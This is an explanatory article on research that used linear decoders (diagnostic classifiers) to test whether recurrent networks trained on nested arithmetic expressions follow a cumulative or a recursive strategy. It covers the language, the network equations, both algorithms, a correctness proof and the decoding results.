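# Cumulative and recursive strategies in recurrent networks trained on arithmetic expressions

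## What were the networks trained to do, and how well did they do it?

Recurrent neural networks are computer models that process a sequence one item at a time and carry a fixed number of values from each step to the next. In the mid-2010s they were the standard tool for translation and many other language tasks. Sentences nest phrases inside phrases, but a recurrent network has no built-in rules or symbols for handling nesting, and no built-in store for unfinished phrases. It was an open question whether such a network could learn to compute the meaning of nested structures, and by what method. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam studied this question using a very small artificial language of bracketed sums and differences, in which the meaning of an expression such as (5 - (2 + 3)) is its answer.

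A reader going from left to right can reach that answer in more than one way. One can work out each bracket separately and combine the results afterwards (the recursive strategy), or keep a running total and add or subtract each number as it arrives (the cumulative strategy). Both give the right answer, so a correct answer does not show which one a network used. To find out, Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016), in *Diagnostic Classifiers*, trained a second, much simpler model, a decoder, to predict the intermediate values of each strategy from the values that the network carries along. *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) extended the work, as did Hupkes's doctoral thesis, *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing* (2020). Looking for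 a strategy only makes sense if the networks can do the task, which depends on what exactly the task was.

### The arithmetic language

The language has 25 words: the 21 integers from -10 to 10, plus, minus, and the two brackets. To the network, "-ten" is one symbol, not a minus followed by a ten. The input doesn't indicate that seven is one more than six, or that a bracket is a different sort of thing from a number, so the network has to learn this in training.

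Every operator has its own pair of brackets around itself and its two operands, so precedence rules are unnecessary. L1 is the set of the 21 numbers. For k > 1, Lk contains every expression of the form (a + b) or (a - b) in which a comes from Lm, b comes from Ln, and m + n = k. An expression in Lk therefore contains k numbers. For example, (5 + 3) belongs to L2, while ((2 - -3) - 6) and (2 - (-3 - 6)) belong to L3.

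Those two L3 expressions contain the same numbers and operators in the same order, yet the first equals -1 and the second 11. Only subtraction makes the placement of brackets matter. In (a + (b + c)), the inner brackets can be removed without changing the result, but in (a - (b - c)), the outer minus reverses the inner one, so c is added. Strictly, the brackets matter because subtraction is not associative, meaning that regrouping the operands changes the result, though Veldhoen and colleagues attribute the brackets' role to minus being non-commutative.

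The same pair shows the two extremes of shape. A left-branching expression nests only in the left operand, as ((2 - -3) - 6) does, and a right-branching one only in the right operand. With nine numbers, a fully left-branching expression (the set L9L) opens all eight brackets before its first number and closes one after each number from the second onwards. A fully right-branching expression (L9R) opens its brackets one at a time and closes all eight at the end. Most expressions mix the two kinds of branching. Nine numbers can nest in 1,430 shapes, of which only one is fully left-branching and one fully right-branching.

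Brackets also make the sequences long. An expression with k numbers has k - 1 operators and two brackets per operator, for a total of k + 3(k - 1) = 4k - 3 symbols. An L9 expression has nine numbers, eight operators and sixteen brackets, or 33 symbols. An L3 expression has 9 symbols and an L7 expression has 25.

### How a recurrent network reads an expression

Each of the 25 words corresponds to a vector of two numbers, $x$, which training adjusts along with everything else. After the symbol at position $t$ the network holds a hidden state $h_t$, here a vector of 15 numbers, which it computes from the current word and the previous hidden state:

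$$h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

The network applies the same function $f$ at every step. When it reaches the twenty-first symbol, everything it retains of the first twenty is in the hidden state (an LSTM, described below, has a second vector for this). After the last symbol, a linear readout computes the network's answer as a weighted sum of the hidden state's 15 numbers plus a constant.

The three types of network differ only in $f$. The oldest is the simple recurrent network (SRN), which Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990:

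$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

The matrix $W$ maps the word into the hidden state, $U$ maps the old hidden state into the new one, $b$ is a constant vector, and tanh squashes each component to between -1 and 1. An SRN recomputes every component at every symbol, even at a bracket that doesn't change the sum. To keep a value across ten symbols, the SRN has to reproduce it ten times, passing it through tanh each time.

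SRNs could in theory preserve information over many steps, but they often fail to learn to do so. Hupkes attributes this to the vanishing gradient. Training estimates how a small change in each weight would alter the final error, and to account for an early symbol's effect, it has to trace that effect back through every later step. In an SRN, the error signal usually shrinks along the way.

Gated networks ease the problem by learning when to leave a value alone. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which dates from 2014, first computes two gates, the reset gate $r_t$ and the update gate $z_t$. Each is a vector of 15 values between 0 and 1, because $\sigma$, the logistic function, squashes its input into that range:

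$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)$$

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)$$

It then computes a candidate for the new hidden state, and blends the candidate with the old state:

$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh(W x_t + U_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b_h)$$

$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes componentwise multiplication. When the reset gate for a component is near 0, that component's old value has almost no effect on the candidate. An update gate near 1 carries the component to the next step almost unchanged, while one near 0 replaces it with the candidate's value. A GRU can therefore keep one component nearly constant through a run of brackets while updating another.

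The last equation is from Hupkes and colleagues (2018). Veldhoen and colleagues and the background chapter of the thesis swap the weights, putting $1 - z_t$ on the old state and $z_t$ on the candidate. The two forms can express exactly the same networks, since a gate value of 0.9 in one is 0.1 in the other. The difference matters for reading the results about gates, especially because the thesis's chapter on arithmetic describes an update gate near 1 as one that remembers, which fits the 2018 equation and not the thesis's own.

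The third type, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), is older than the GRU. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed it in 1997 to get around the vanishing gradient. It has two state vectors, the hidden state $h_t$ and a separate memory cell $c_t$. It computes each of its three gates, forget ($f_t$), input ($i_t$) and output ($o_t$), from the current word and the previous hidden state, as shown above for the GRU.

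$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $\tilde{c}_t$ is a candidate, again a squashed mixture of the current word and the previous hidden state. With the forget gate at 1 and the input gate at 0, the memory cell keeps its content indefinitely. Since the two gates are independent, both can be open at once, so the cell can add new content to what it already holds. Its values are also not confined to the range between -1 and 1, which bears on whether such a network could in principle keep a running total. The output gate controls how much of the cell's content enters the hidden state, and the readout uses only the hidden state.

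All of these networks are tiny. Going by their equations, an SRN with 15 hidden units and two-dimensional word vectors has 270 weights in its recurrent part, while a GRU of the same size has 810 and an LSTM has 1,080. The word vectors add 50 weights and the readout adds 16.

### Training

Each network was trained on 15,000 expressions with randomly generated bracket structures, 3,000 each from L1, L2, L4, L5 and L7. Training excluded L3, L6, L8 and L9 to test whether a network could handle lengths it had not been trained on. Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 SRNs and 20 GRUs, each with its own random starting weights and its own random sample of expressions. Hupkes also reports 20 LSTMs.

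The networks were trained to minimise the squared difference between their answer and the true answer, averaged over batches of 24 expressions. Adam, a standard optimiser, adjusted the word vectors, recurrent weights and readout together, with a learning rate of 0.001. The error was measured only at the last symbol. Training included no labels for intermediate values, for which brackets matched, or for the structure that brackets mark, so any strategy found in a trained network was learned from final answers alone.

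### Task error by length

The test sets were large samples from every length, L1 to L9. L1 has only 21 members and L2 only 882, so 3,000 training draws cover all or nearly all of them, and a network could succeed on them by memorizing. Memorizing can't explain success on longer expressions such as L7, which has some 15 trillion members. A network that does well on a fresh L7 sample must have learned something that carries over from the 3,000 it saw. L3 and L6 were not in the training set but fall between lengths that were. L8 and L9 are longer than anything in training, and some of their members also nest more deeply. A fully branching L9 expression has brackets eight deep, compared with at most six in L7.

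The GRUs and LSTMs handled all of this fairly well. In the thesis, their average error rises slowly as expressions contain more numbers, and it does not jump at the four unseen lengths. Hupkes and colleagues say that most of the GRUs, but not all, generalised convincingly. The best GRU did far worse on fully right-branching expressions than on fully left-branching ones, a difference that averages over random shapes hide.

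The SRNs did much worse. Three of the 20 had a high error even on L3. L3 expressions are only nine symbols long and fall between the L2 and L4 expressions in the training set, so a network with any working treatment of brackets should handle them. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that these three had captured no structural knowledge and left them out of their plot, so the SRN average there covers only the other 17. Those 17 are harder to judge. In the thesis, even the best SRN has an error well above that of the average gated network, but Hupkes allows that the SRNs may have learned something, though it is unclear what.

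In an extended abstract with the same title as the full paper, Hupkes and Zuidema (2018) write that simple recurrent networks (SRNs) "cannot find a generalising solution to this task". This claim is stronger than the one in the full paper, and the experiment does not support it. The experiment shows only that 20 SRNs of one size, trained with one optimiser and one learning rate, did not find a good solution. A larger SRN or another training regime might have done better.

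The 2016 and 2018 papers plot the mean squared error, and the thesis plots the mean absolute error, so the heights of their error curves are not comparable. Squaring gives large errors far more weight. For example, if four answers are each off by 3, or if three are off by 1 and one is off by 9, the mean absolute error is 3 in both cases, but the mean squared error is 9 in the first case and 21 in the second.

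Error also grows with length even for a network that has learned nothing. If the sampling favours no number or operator over another, a model that always answers 0 would have a mean squared error of about 37 on L1 and about 330 on L9, because longer expressions have more widely scattered answers. Its mean absolute error would be about 5 on L1 and 14 or 15 on L9. A rising error curve is therefore not in itself a sign of failure. The readout gives a real number such as 6.8, and "accuracy" in these papers means how close the answers are to the truth on average, not the share of expressions that a network gets exactly right. How close counts as good is partly subjective. Veldhoen and colleagues called the accuracy of their gated networks "reasonable", and Hupkes and colleagues called it "high".

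The 2016 and 2018 papers also include a tree-structured network (TreeRNN) for comparison with the recurrent networks. The TreeRNN is given the bracket structure and applies one learned function to each bracket in turn, starting with the innermost, so it is recursive by construction. Its vectors are two-dimensional, which made it possible to plot how a neural network can carry out a single addition or subtraction.

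### One experiment, several publications

Sara Veldhoen introduced the arithmetic language in her 2015 master's thesis. The 2016 workshop paper has the first result on the GRU, including the comparison of the two strategies, and gives task error only for the best network of each type. It calls the cumulative strategy "incremental", but the later name is better because both strategies work through the expression incrementally, one symbol at a time. The paper's term for a decoder, "diagnostic classifier", stayed in use.

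In another workshop paper in 2017, Hupkes and Zuidema applied the method to the gates of the GRU. The full paper by Hupkes and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2018, describes the strategies in more detail. It reports averages over 20 GRUs and the 17 better SRNs, whereas the 2016 paper reported only the best network of each type. The extended abstract, also from 2018, condenses the full paper and omits the tree-structured network.

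Chapter 3 of the thesis describes the experiment again, once more without the tree-structured network, and adds LSTMs and a refined hypothesis about how the networks keep track of minus signs. The LSTM results bear on task error and on how the networks track minus signs. The comparison between the recursive and cumulative strategies still rests on one GRU, and the correlations that summarise it are the same to two decimals in the 2016, 2018 and 2020 publications. Because all three report the same measurement, their agreement does not show whether the other 19 GRUs, or any of the LSTMs, would have given the same result.

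## How do the recursive and cumulative strategies work, and where do they differ?

Both strategies are short programs that read an expression from left to right, one symbol at a time, as the networks have to. Each program updates a few variables at every symbol. One variable, which the papers call "result" in both programs, holds the answer once the last bracket has closed. Until then, it holds the value so far of the innermost open bracket (the bracket result) in the recursive strategy, and the sum, with correct signs, of all the numbers read so far (the running total) in the cumulative strategy.

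### The two algorithms

Besides its result, each program has a mode, plus or minus, which determines whether it adds or subtracts the next number. Both programs store modes on a stack, which returns the newest item first. This suits brackets because the last bracket opened is always the first to close. Only the recursive program has a second stack, for unfinished results.

Both programs start with a result of 0, a mode of plus and nothing on the stacks. In the version that Hupkes and colleagues published in 2018, they then apply these rules:

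| Symbol | Recursive strategy | Cumulative strategy |
|---|---|---|
| ( | Put the mode and the result on their stacks, then set the result to 0 and the mode to plus | Put the mode on its stack and leave it unchanged |
| a number | Add it to the result or subtract it, according to the mode | The same |
| + | Set the mode to plus | Do nothing |
| - | Set the mode to minus | Reverse the mode |
| ) | Take the newest mode and the newest result off their stacks, then add the bracket's value to that result or subtract it, according to that mode | Take the newest mode off the stack and make it the current mode |

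In the recursive strategy, an opening bracket interrupts a calculation. In (5 - (2 + 3)), when the inner bracket opens, the program has read "5 -" but has nothing to subtract yet. It puts the 5 and the minus on their stacks and evaluates (2 + 3) as if it were the whole expression. When the inner bracket closes with a value of 5, the program retrieves the earlier 5 and the minus, and computes 5 - 5 = 0.

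The cumulative program works through the expression without interruption. In the same expression, it subtracts the 2 from the 5 as soon as the 2 arrives, leaving 3, and then subtracts the 3, leaving 0. This works because the subtraction mode set by the outer minus carries over into the bracket, and the plus between 2 and 3 doesn't change it. A minus there would have reversed the mode, and the program would have added the 3. At a closing bracket, the program returns to the mode it was in when the bracket opened.

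Hupkes and colleagues describe the running total as a prediction of the solution, available at any point in the expression. It is the answer the expression would have if all the remaining numbers were zero. If every number is equally likely to be sampled, the remaining numbers average to zero, so the running total is also the expected answer given the symbols so far. The bracket result has no such relation to the final answer until the brackets close.

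### A worked example

Hupkes and colleagues illustrate both strategies with (5 - ((2 - 3) + 7)), an L4 expression of 13 symbols whose answer is -1. The table shows the value of every variable just after each symbol is read, with the newest item on a stack at the right.

| Step | Symbol | Running total | Cumulative mode | Cumulative mode stack | Bracket result | Recursive mode | Recursive mode stack | Result stack |
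|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 0 | + | + | 0 | + | + | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | + | + | 5 | + | + | 0 |
| 3 | - | 5 | - | + | 5 | - | + | 0 |
| 4 | ( | 5 | - | + - | 0 | + | + - | 0, 5 |
| 5 | ( | 5 | - | + - - | 0 | + | + - + | 0, 5, 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | - | + - - | 2 | + | + - + | 0, 5, 0 |
| 7 | - | 3 | + | + - - | 2 | - | + - + | 0, 5, 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 6 | + | + - - | -1 | - | + - + | 0, 5, 0 |
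| 9 | ) | 6 | - | + - | -1 | + | + - | 0, 5 |
| 10 | + | 6 | - | + - | -1 | + | + - | 0, 5 |
| 11 | 7 | -1 | - | + - | 6 | + | + - | 0, 5 |
| 12 | ) | -1 | - | + | -1 | - | + | 0 |
| 13 | ) | -1 | + | empty | -1 | + | empty | empty |

The programs first differ at step 4. The recursive program stores the 5 until step 12, when it subtracts the value of the finished bracket, 6, from it. By then the cumulative program has already added or subtracted every number. After the 3 at step 8, the recursive program's bracket result is -1 (2 - 3), while the cumulative program's running total is 6 (5 - 2 + 3). Differences like this make it possible to test the strategies against each other.

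The word "mode" also means something slightly different in each program. The recursive mode is a number's sign within its own bracket, while the cumulative mode is its sign in the whole expression. At step 8 the recursive mode is minus because the 3 comes after a minus sign, but the cumulative mode is plus because that minus sign is inside a bracket that the program is subtracting.

### An error in the 2016 pseudocode

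The recursive program that Veldhoen and colleagues printed in 2016 sets the result to 0 at an opening bracket but omits the instruction to set the mode to plus. In (5 - (2 + 3)), the mode is therefore still minus when the program reaches the 2, so it subtracts 2 from 0 to get -2. It then adds 3 to get 1, and at the closing bracket it computes 5 - 1, returning 4 instead of 0. This error can affect only expressions where a minus comes directly before an opening bracket, because in all others the mode is already plus whenever a bracket opens.

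The preprint that Hupkes and colleagues posted in November 2017 and the journal version both include the missing instruction. Neither mentions the correction, and none of the papers says whether the experiment's code also lacked the instruction. If it did, the decoders for the recursive strategy learned from partly wrong targets. The matching correlations in the 2016 and 2018 papers don't show whether the code was correct, because both papers report the same measurement.

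### Why a running total gives the right answer

The papers present the cumulative program without a proof that it always returns the right answer. A proof takes only school algebra. Call the numbers in an expression $x_1, \dots, x_k$, from left to right. Multiplying out the brackets turns the expression into a plain sum in which each number occurs once, with a sign $s_i$ in front of it that is either +1 or -1:

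$$\text{answer} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i x_i$$

A number on its own has the sign +1. Joining two expressions with a plus changes no signs. Joining them with a minus reverses the sign of every number in the right operand and leaves the left operand alone. The sign of $x_i$ therefore depends only on $n_i$, the number of minus signs that have $x_i$ somewhere in their right operand:

$$s_i = (-1)^{n_i}$$

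So $s_i$ is -1 if $n_i$ is odd and +1 if it is even. The minus in a word such as "-three" is part of the number and isn't counted.

In the worked example, the 5 is not in the right operand of any minus sign, the 2 and the 7 are each in the right operand of one, and the 3 is in the right operands of two. The answer is therefore 5 - 2 + 3 - 7 = -1. By the same formula, the expressions ((2 - -3) - 6) and (2 - (-3 - 6)) have different answers because the 6 is in the right operand of one minus sign in the first and two in the second, so it is subtracted in the first and added in the second. The other signs stay the same.

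Grashoff (2021), in *On how transformers learn to understand and evaluate nested arithmetic expressions*, states the same rule in words. Grashoff trained transformers, which process all the symbols of a sequence in parallel, on a variant of the arithmetic language. One hypothesis was that they count the minus signs governing each number, flip the number's sign if the count is odd, and add up the results. A transformer could in principle work out all the signs before adding anything. Several procedures can therefore implement the sign formula, and the cumulative program is one that applies it from left to right.

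A left-to-right program can apply it because a minus affects only numbers to its right, so everything that determines $s_i$ comes before $x_i$. But if the language had multiplication, the 2 in ((2 + 3) × 4) would contribute 8 to the answer, and a program couldn't know that before reading the 4.

The cumulative mode equals $s_i$ when $x_i$ arrives. To see why, suppose the mode matches a bracket's sign when that bracket opens. The left operand has the same sign as the bracket, and the program hasn't changed the mode, so the mode is also correct for the left operand. If the left operand is itself a bracket, closing it restores the mode. A plus then leaves the mode unchanged and a minus reverses it, so the mode is correct for the right operand. The outermost bracket opens in the plus mode, which is correct, so the mode is correct for everything inside it.

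This argument holds only if every bracket contains exactly one operator, as is always the case in the arithmetic language. If (9 - 4 - 3) were a legal expression, the cumulative program would reverse its mode twice and return 9 - 4 + 3 = 8. The recursive program would return the correct answer, 2, because it sets its mode at each operator instead of reversing it.

### How the running total relates to the bracket result

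A simple equation, which the papers do not give, connects the two quantities. Suppose that $d$ brackets are open after some symbol, and number them from the outermost (1) to the innermost ($d$). Let $r_j$ be the value so far of bracket $j$, not counting any bracket inside it that is still open. Then $r_d$ is the bracket result, and $r_1, \dots, r_{d-1}$ are on the result stack, on top of a 0 that the program put there at the first symbol. Let $\sigma_j$ be the sign of bracket $j$ in the whole expression, which follows the same rule as the sign of a number: it is -1 if the bracket lies in the right operand of an odd number of minus signs. The running total $T$ is then

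$$T = \sigma_d r_d + \sum_{j=1}^{d-1} \sigma_j r_j$$

The running total is the bracket result plus the entries of the result stack, each with its sign. The signs come from the cumulative program's mode stack. At step 8 of the worked example, the three open brackets have the values 5, 0 and -1, and the mode stack contains the signs plus, minus and minus. The equation gives 5 - 0 - (-1) = 6, as in the table.

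We can check that the equation always holds by going through the symbols. An opening bracket adds a new term equal to 0, so neither the sum nor the running total changes. Operators change neither side. A number $x$ changes the bracket result by $x$ or $-x$, and multiplying this change by the bracket's sign gives $s_i x$, which is also the change in the running total. At a closing bracket, the recursive program merges the last two terms by adding $r_d to $r_{d-1}$ or subtracting it, and the merged term contributes as much to the sum as the two separate terms did. When the last bracket closes, no unfinished terms remain, so both programs return the same answer.

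The recursive program, with its two stacks, stores everything the equation needs to compute the running total, but the running total does not determine the bracket result. For example, the running total is 3 after both "(5 - (2" and "(6 - (3", but the bracket result is 2 after the first and 3 after the second.

### Where the two results coincide

In a left-branching expression, the recursive and cumulative strategies give the same running result at every symbol. All the brackets open before the first number, so the recursive strategy only puts zeros on its result stack and pluses on its mode stack. Each closing bracket then adds the bracket's result to 0, which leaves it unchanged. For ((2 - -3) - 6), both strategies give 0, 0, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, -1 and -1.

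The results can differ only inside a bracket that is a right operand. When such a bracket opens, its parent already has a value, which the recursive program sets aside and the cumulative program keeps in the total. The difference can last until the bracket closes, including through any brackets nested inside it. In the worked example, the right operand opens at step 4 and closes at step 12. The results differ at all 8 symbols from step 4 to step 11 and agree at the other 5.

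How much room there is for disagreement depends on the shape of the expression:

- In L1 and L2 there are no brackets inside other brackets, so the results always coincide.
- In L9L they coincide at all 33 symbols.
- In L9R the outermost right operand opens at the fourth symbol and closes at the second-to-last, so the results can differ at 28 of the 33.

Hupkes and colleagues plot the results of both strategies for two randomly chosen L9 expressions of mixed shape. In each expression, the results differ at 20 of the 33 symbols. Only symbols where the results differ can distinguish the strategies, which matters when interpreting the decoding results.

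Even inside a right operand, the two strategies sometimes give the same intermediate result by accident. For example, after the 3 in (6 - (3 + 2)), the running total is 6 - 3 = 3, and the bracket's result so far is also 3. In (0 + (4 - 1)), the results agree throughout because the value set aside is 0.

The two results also change differently. The running total changes only when a number arrives, and never by more than 10, the largest number in the language. The bracket result also changes at brackets. It resets to 0 whenever a bracket opens, and when one closes, it can jump by any amount that an earlier part of the expression has built up. One of the two plotted expressions is (((-9 + 0) + (6 + (-8 - 7))) + ((-3 + -1) - (6 - -2))). Near its end, a single closing bracket takes the bracket result from -12 to -30, while the running total stays at -30.

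### What each strategy has to store

The strategies differ in how much they must store, and a fully right-branching expression shows this most clearly. When the eighth and innermost bracket of an L9R expression, (x₁ ± (x₂ ± ... (x₈ ± x₉)...)), opens, seven numbers have arrived. The recursive program can't combine any of them yet, so it keeps all seven on the result stack, along with the modes for combining them later. The cumulative program has already merged them into one total and stores only that total and the modes.

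Seven numbers with 21 possible values each can form about 1.8 billion sequences, and the recursive program has to distinguish all of them. Their running total is a whole number between -70 and 70, so it has only 141 possible values. Veldhoen and colleagues therefore call the cumulative strategy less demanding.

That does not rule out the recursive strategy for a network with 15 hidden units. Leaving out the first entry of each stack, which is always 0 or plus, the recursive program has to hold 16 values in the innermost bracket: seven pending numbers, the bracket result, seven stored modes and the current mode. The cumulative program has to hold nine. If each value took up one component of the hidden state, the recursive strategy would need one more component than the network has. But a network doesn't need to give each value its own component, and shorter or less deeply nested expressions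 require fewer values.

Both strategies need information about earlier operators. Hupkes and colleagues compare (8 - ((5 - 7) - 2)) with (8 + ((5 - 7) - 2)), which differ only in their third symbol, eight places before the 2. In the cumulative strategy, whether to add or subtract the 2 depends on that symbol. The strategy adds the 2 in the first expression, for a total of 12, and subtracts it in the second, for a total of 4. The recursive strategy subtracts the 2 from the result of (5 - 7) in both cases, and needs the earlier operator only when the bracket containing the 2 closes.

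The cumulative program stores a mode at every opening bracket, but a stored mode affects the total only if another number arrives while it is in force. This happens after a left operand closes, because the right operand is still to come. When a right operand closes, its parent closes at the next symbol, so another mode replaces the one just retrieved before it can affect the total. In an L9R expression, all the closing brackets come after the last number, so the cumulative program never uses a stored mode.

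Hupkes and colleagues draw the same contrast when they call the stack crucial for left-branching expressions and irrelevant for right-branching ones. "Crucial" is too strong for expressions that are left-branching throughout. Every mode on the stack is a plus in these expressions, so a program that returned to plus at each closing bracket would do equally well. A version of the strategy that uses a stack only after a minus comes close to this. The stack makes a difference in mixed expressions such as (8 - ((5 - 7) - 2)), where a left operand sits inside a bracket that the program is subtracting.

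Hupkes and colleagues also expect the strategies to differ in their sensitivity to noise, but they don't work out how. Suppose one stored mode flips between plus and minus. In the recursive strategy, the program then combines a finished bracket with the wrong sign, so the bracket's contribution is off by twice its value, whether it was a left or a right operand. In the cumulative strategy, the flip doesn't affect the total if the bracket was a right operand. If it was a left operand, the program applies the wrong sign to every number in the right operand that comes next, and the total is off by twice that right operand's value.

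The cumulative program is more vulnerable than the recursive one to errors in the current mode. If the mode is wrong when a right operand opens, every number in that operand enters the total with the wrong sign. In a fully right-branching expression, which needs nothing from the stack, the error affects every number from there to the end.

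## What did decoders find in the networks' hidden states?

To tell the two strategies apart, Hupkes and colleagues had to examine a network's internal activity. They chose the best of their 20 GRUs and began by plotting this activity, the usual method at the time.

### Plots of units and gates

In 2015, Andrej Karpathy and colleagues plotted individual units (components of the state) of a network that predicts text one character at a time. Some units had a recognisable function, such as tracking whether the text was inside quotation marks. Hupkes and colleagues made the same kind of plot for the GRU as it processed three expressions. Each row is a symbol, each column is one of the 15 units, and the colour shows the unit's value. They printed the cumulative mode next to each row and the readout's weight for each unit underneath.

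Units 1 and 12 changed sharply whenever the mode went from plus to minus. Unit 15 seemed to respond to minus signs in the input, though it appeared to have other functions too, and unit 10 might have marked the part of the expression that a minus sign applies to. The readout weight was negative for unit 1 and close to zero for unit 12, but unit 12's value still fed into the next hidden state. A unit that tracked the mode wouldn't need any weight in the readout, because the mode determines whether later numbers are added or subtracted and is always plus again by the time the last bracket closes.

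These patterns suggest that the network tracks the mode, but they fit either strategy. A minus sign outside all inner brackets switches the mode from plus to minus in both programs, so a unit that reacts there could belong to either. Hupkes and colleagues add that it is hard to tell from such a plot whether the network computes the mode or the two units merely correlate with it. Checking thousands of expressions by eye is also impractical. Plots of single units would miss a variable spread across several units, such as a running total carried by six units that each carry something else too.

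Following Karpathy and colleagues, Hupkes and colleagues counted how often each gate in the GRU was almost fully shut (below 0.1) or almost fully open (above 0.9). Most update gates reached only one of these extremes, if either. Some units kept their old value a substantial part of the time, and a few did so more often in longer expressions. Several reset gates were below 0.1 much of the time. Hupkes and colleagues call this "feedforward mode" and say that a unit whose update gate is also near 0 bases its value on the current input alone.

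The equations don't quite support that reading. A unit's reset gate controls how much of that unit's old value enters the candidates for all 15 units, so even when both of a unit's own gates are shut, its candidate can still depend on the old values of the other 14. Every reset gate must be near 0 for the candidate to depend only on the current input.

The counts measure how long a unit holds a value but don't identify the value. Both strategies need to store something over time, either a total or a set of unfinished results, so long-held values are consistent with either one. The increase with length could come from the brackets, which make up two of the five symbols in an L2 expression and 16 of the 33 in an L9 expression. A unit that stays constant at brackets will therefore stay constant more often in longer expressions.

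### From a strategy to a decoder

Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema had already used a different approach in 2016, which begins with a hypothesis. If a network keeps track of some variable, it should be possible to recover that variable from the hidden state. To test this, they first run one of the symbolic programs on an expression and write down the variable's value after every symbol. For (5 - (2 + 3)), the three variables that they tested have these values:

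| Variable | ( | 5 | - | ( | 2 | + | 3 | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bracket result | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cumulative mode | + | + | - | - | - | - | - | - | + |

They then run the trained network on the same expression and record its hidden state after every symbol, which gives nine pairs of a hidden state and a target value for each variable. Finally, they fit a decoder to the pairs from many expressions. For the running total or the bracket result, the decoder is a weighted sum of the 15 hidden values plus a constant:

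$$\hat{y}_t = w \cdot h_t + b$$

Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the decoder's estimate of the target after symbol $t$, $w$ contains 15 weights, and $b$ is the constant. Each decoder uses the same 16 numbers at every symbol of every expression. The mode has only two values, so its decoder is a linear classifier, which chooses plus or minus depending on whether the weighted sum is above or below a threshold.

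Veldhoen and colleagues kept the network's weights fixed while fitting the decoder. Otherwise, the fitting could have changed the network to compute the running total when it hadn't before.

Looking at a single unit in a plot is like using a decoder with only one nonzero weight. The full decoder can also find a variable spread over several units, and its error can be measured over thousands of expressions, whereas the plots were judged by eye. Hupkes and colleagues place the method at what the vision scientist David Marr called the algorithmic level, meaning that it tests which intermediate values a system computes, regardless of the machinery. They also note that it resembles methods other groups published at about the same time. One of those groups, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, called their linear classifiers "probes", now the more common name for such decoders.

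### Why the decoder is linear

The decoder should only read out what the hidden state contains "rather than perform complex computations itself", in the words of both papers. A powerful enough decoder could work out the running total from a hidden state that only recorded the symbols so far, so its success would be weak evidence that the network had computed the total. Hupkes and colleagues also point out that the network's own readout is linear, so it is reasonable to expect a linear decoder to find what the network has computed. They warn that a more complex decoder, if applied to the gates instead of the hidden state, might infer features that the network doesn't use.

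For this pair of strategies, linear decoders have another advantage that the papers don't mention. To get the running total from what the recursive strategy stores, a decoder would have to multiply each unfinished result by its sign. If the network kept results and signs in separate units, a linear decoder couldn't do this, because its weights are fixed while the signs vary between expressions. A nonlinear decoder could learn the multiplication and find a running total that the network had never computed. The running total is a plain sum of the stored results, which a linear decoder could compute, only in expressions without minus signs.

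According to Hupkes and colleagues, high decoder accuracy "indicates that the hypothesised information is indeed computed by the network", while low accuracy suggests that the hidden state doesn't represent it. Veldhoen and colleagues had earlier interpreted high accuracy more cautiously, writing that accurate prediction "supports the hypothesis" that the network computes the values.

Later work on language models shows why a decoder's accuracy is not enough to conclude that a network uses some information or lacks it. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, decoded the carries in multi-digit addition from a model's activations, but manipulating this information didn't reliably control the model's answers. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that a linear probe recovered the results of calculations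 poorly, while other probes, including a small neural network, recovered 80 to 90% of them from the best layers, so the activations contained the results in a form that the linear probe couldn't decode well.

Researchers still use linear decoders for variables like the running total. *Register Tokens for Bounded-State Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes predicted a running total from a language model's memory slots during chains of additions and subtractions, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.84.

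### What the decoders recovered

The researchers trained three decoders on the GRU's hidden states, one for each row of the table above. They did not train one for the contents of the recursive program's result stack, which would have tested directly for the recursive strategy. In (5 - (2 + 3)), they would have tried to recover the 5 while the network was reading the inner bracket. A cumulative program doesn't need to keep the 5 separately once it has subtracted the 2. Their actual test of the recursive strategy covered only the value of the innermost open bracket.

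The decoders for the running total and the bracket result use the same hidden states with different weights, so both could succeed if a network carried both values. The case against the recursive strategy therefore depends on the poor decoding of the bracket result, and not simply on the good decoding of the running total.

Decoders predicted the running total with a lower mean squared error than the bracket result. Hupkes and colleagues then compared trajectories, the sequences of decoded values from the first symbol to the last, with the sequences of target values. Over 5,000 L9 expressions, the correlation (Pearson's r) was 0.95 for the running total and 0.52 for the bracket result.

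A correlation of 1 means that the decoded values rise and fall exactly in proportion to the targets. The squared correlation is the share of the targets' variation that the decoded values account for. This is about 90% for the running total and 27% for the bracket result, if the calculation pools the symbols of all the expressions. Correlation ignores scale, so a decoder whose estimates were always half the true value would still score 1. Mean squared error would penalise that decoder, so it helps that both measures favour the running total.

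The two targets are equal at every symbol outside a right operand, so the hidden states of a network that held only the running total would still correlate somewhat with the bracket result. The 0.52 therefore doesn't mean that the network follows the recursive strategy about half the time. The mistake in the 2016 pseudocode could also have affected the figure if the experiment's code shared it.

The third decoder recovered the cumulative mode with accuracies between 0.98 and 1.0 in expressions with up to five numbers. On L9 its accuracy was 0.93, or two to three wrong symbols out of 33. The publications give no baseline for these figures, such as the accuracy of always answering plus.

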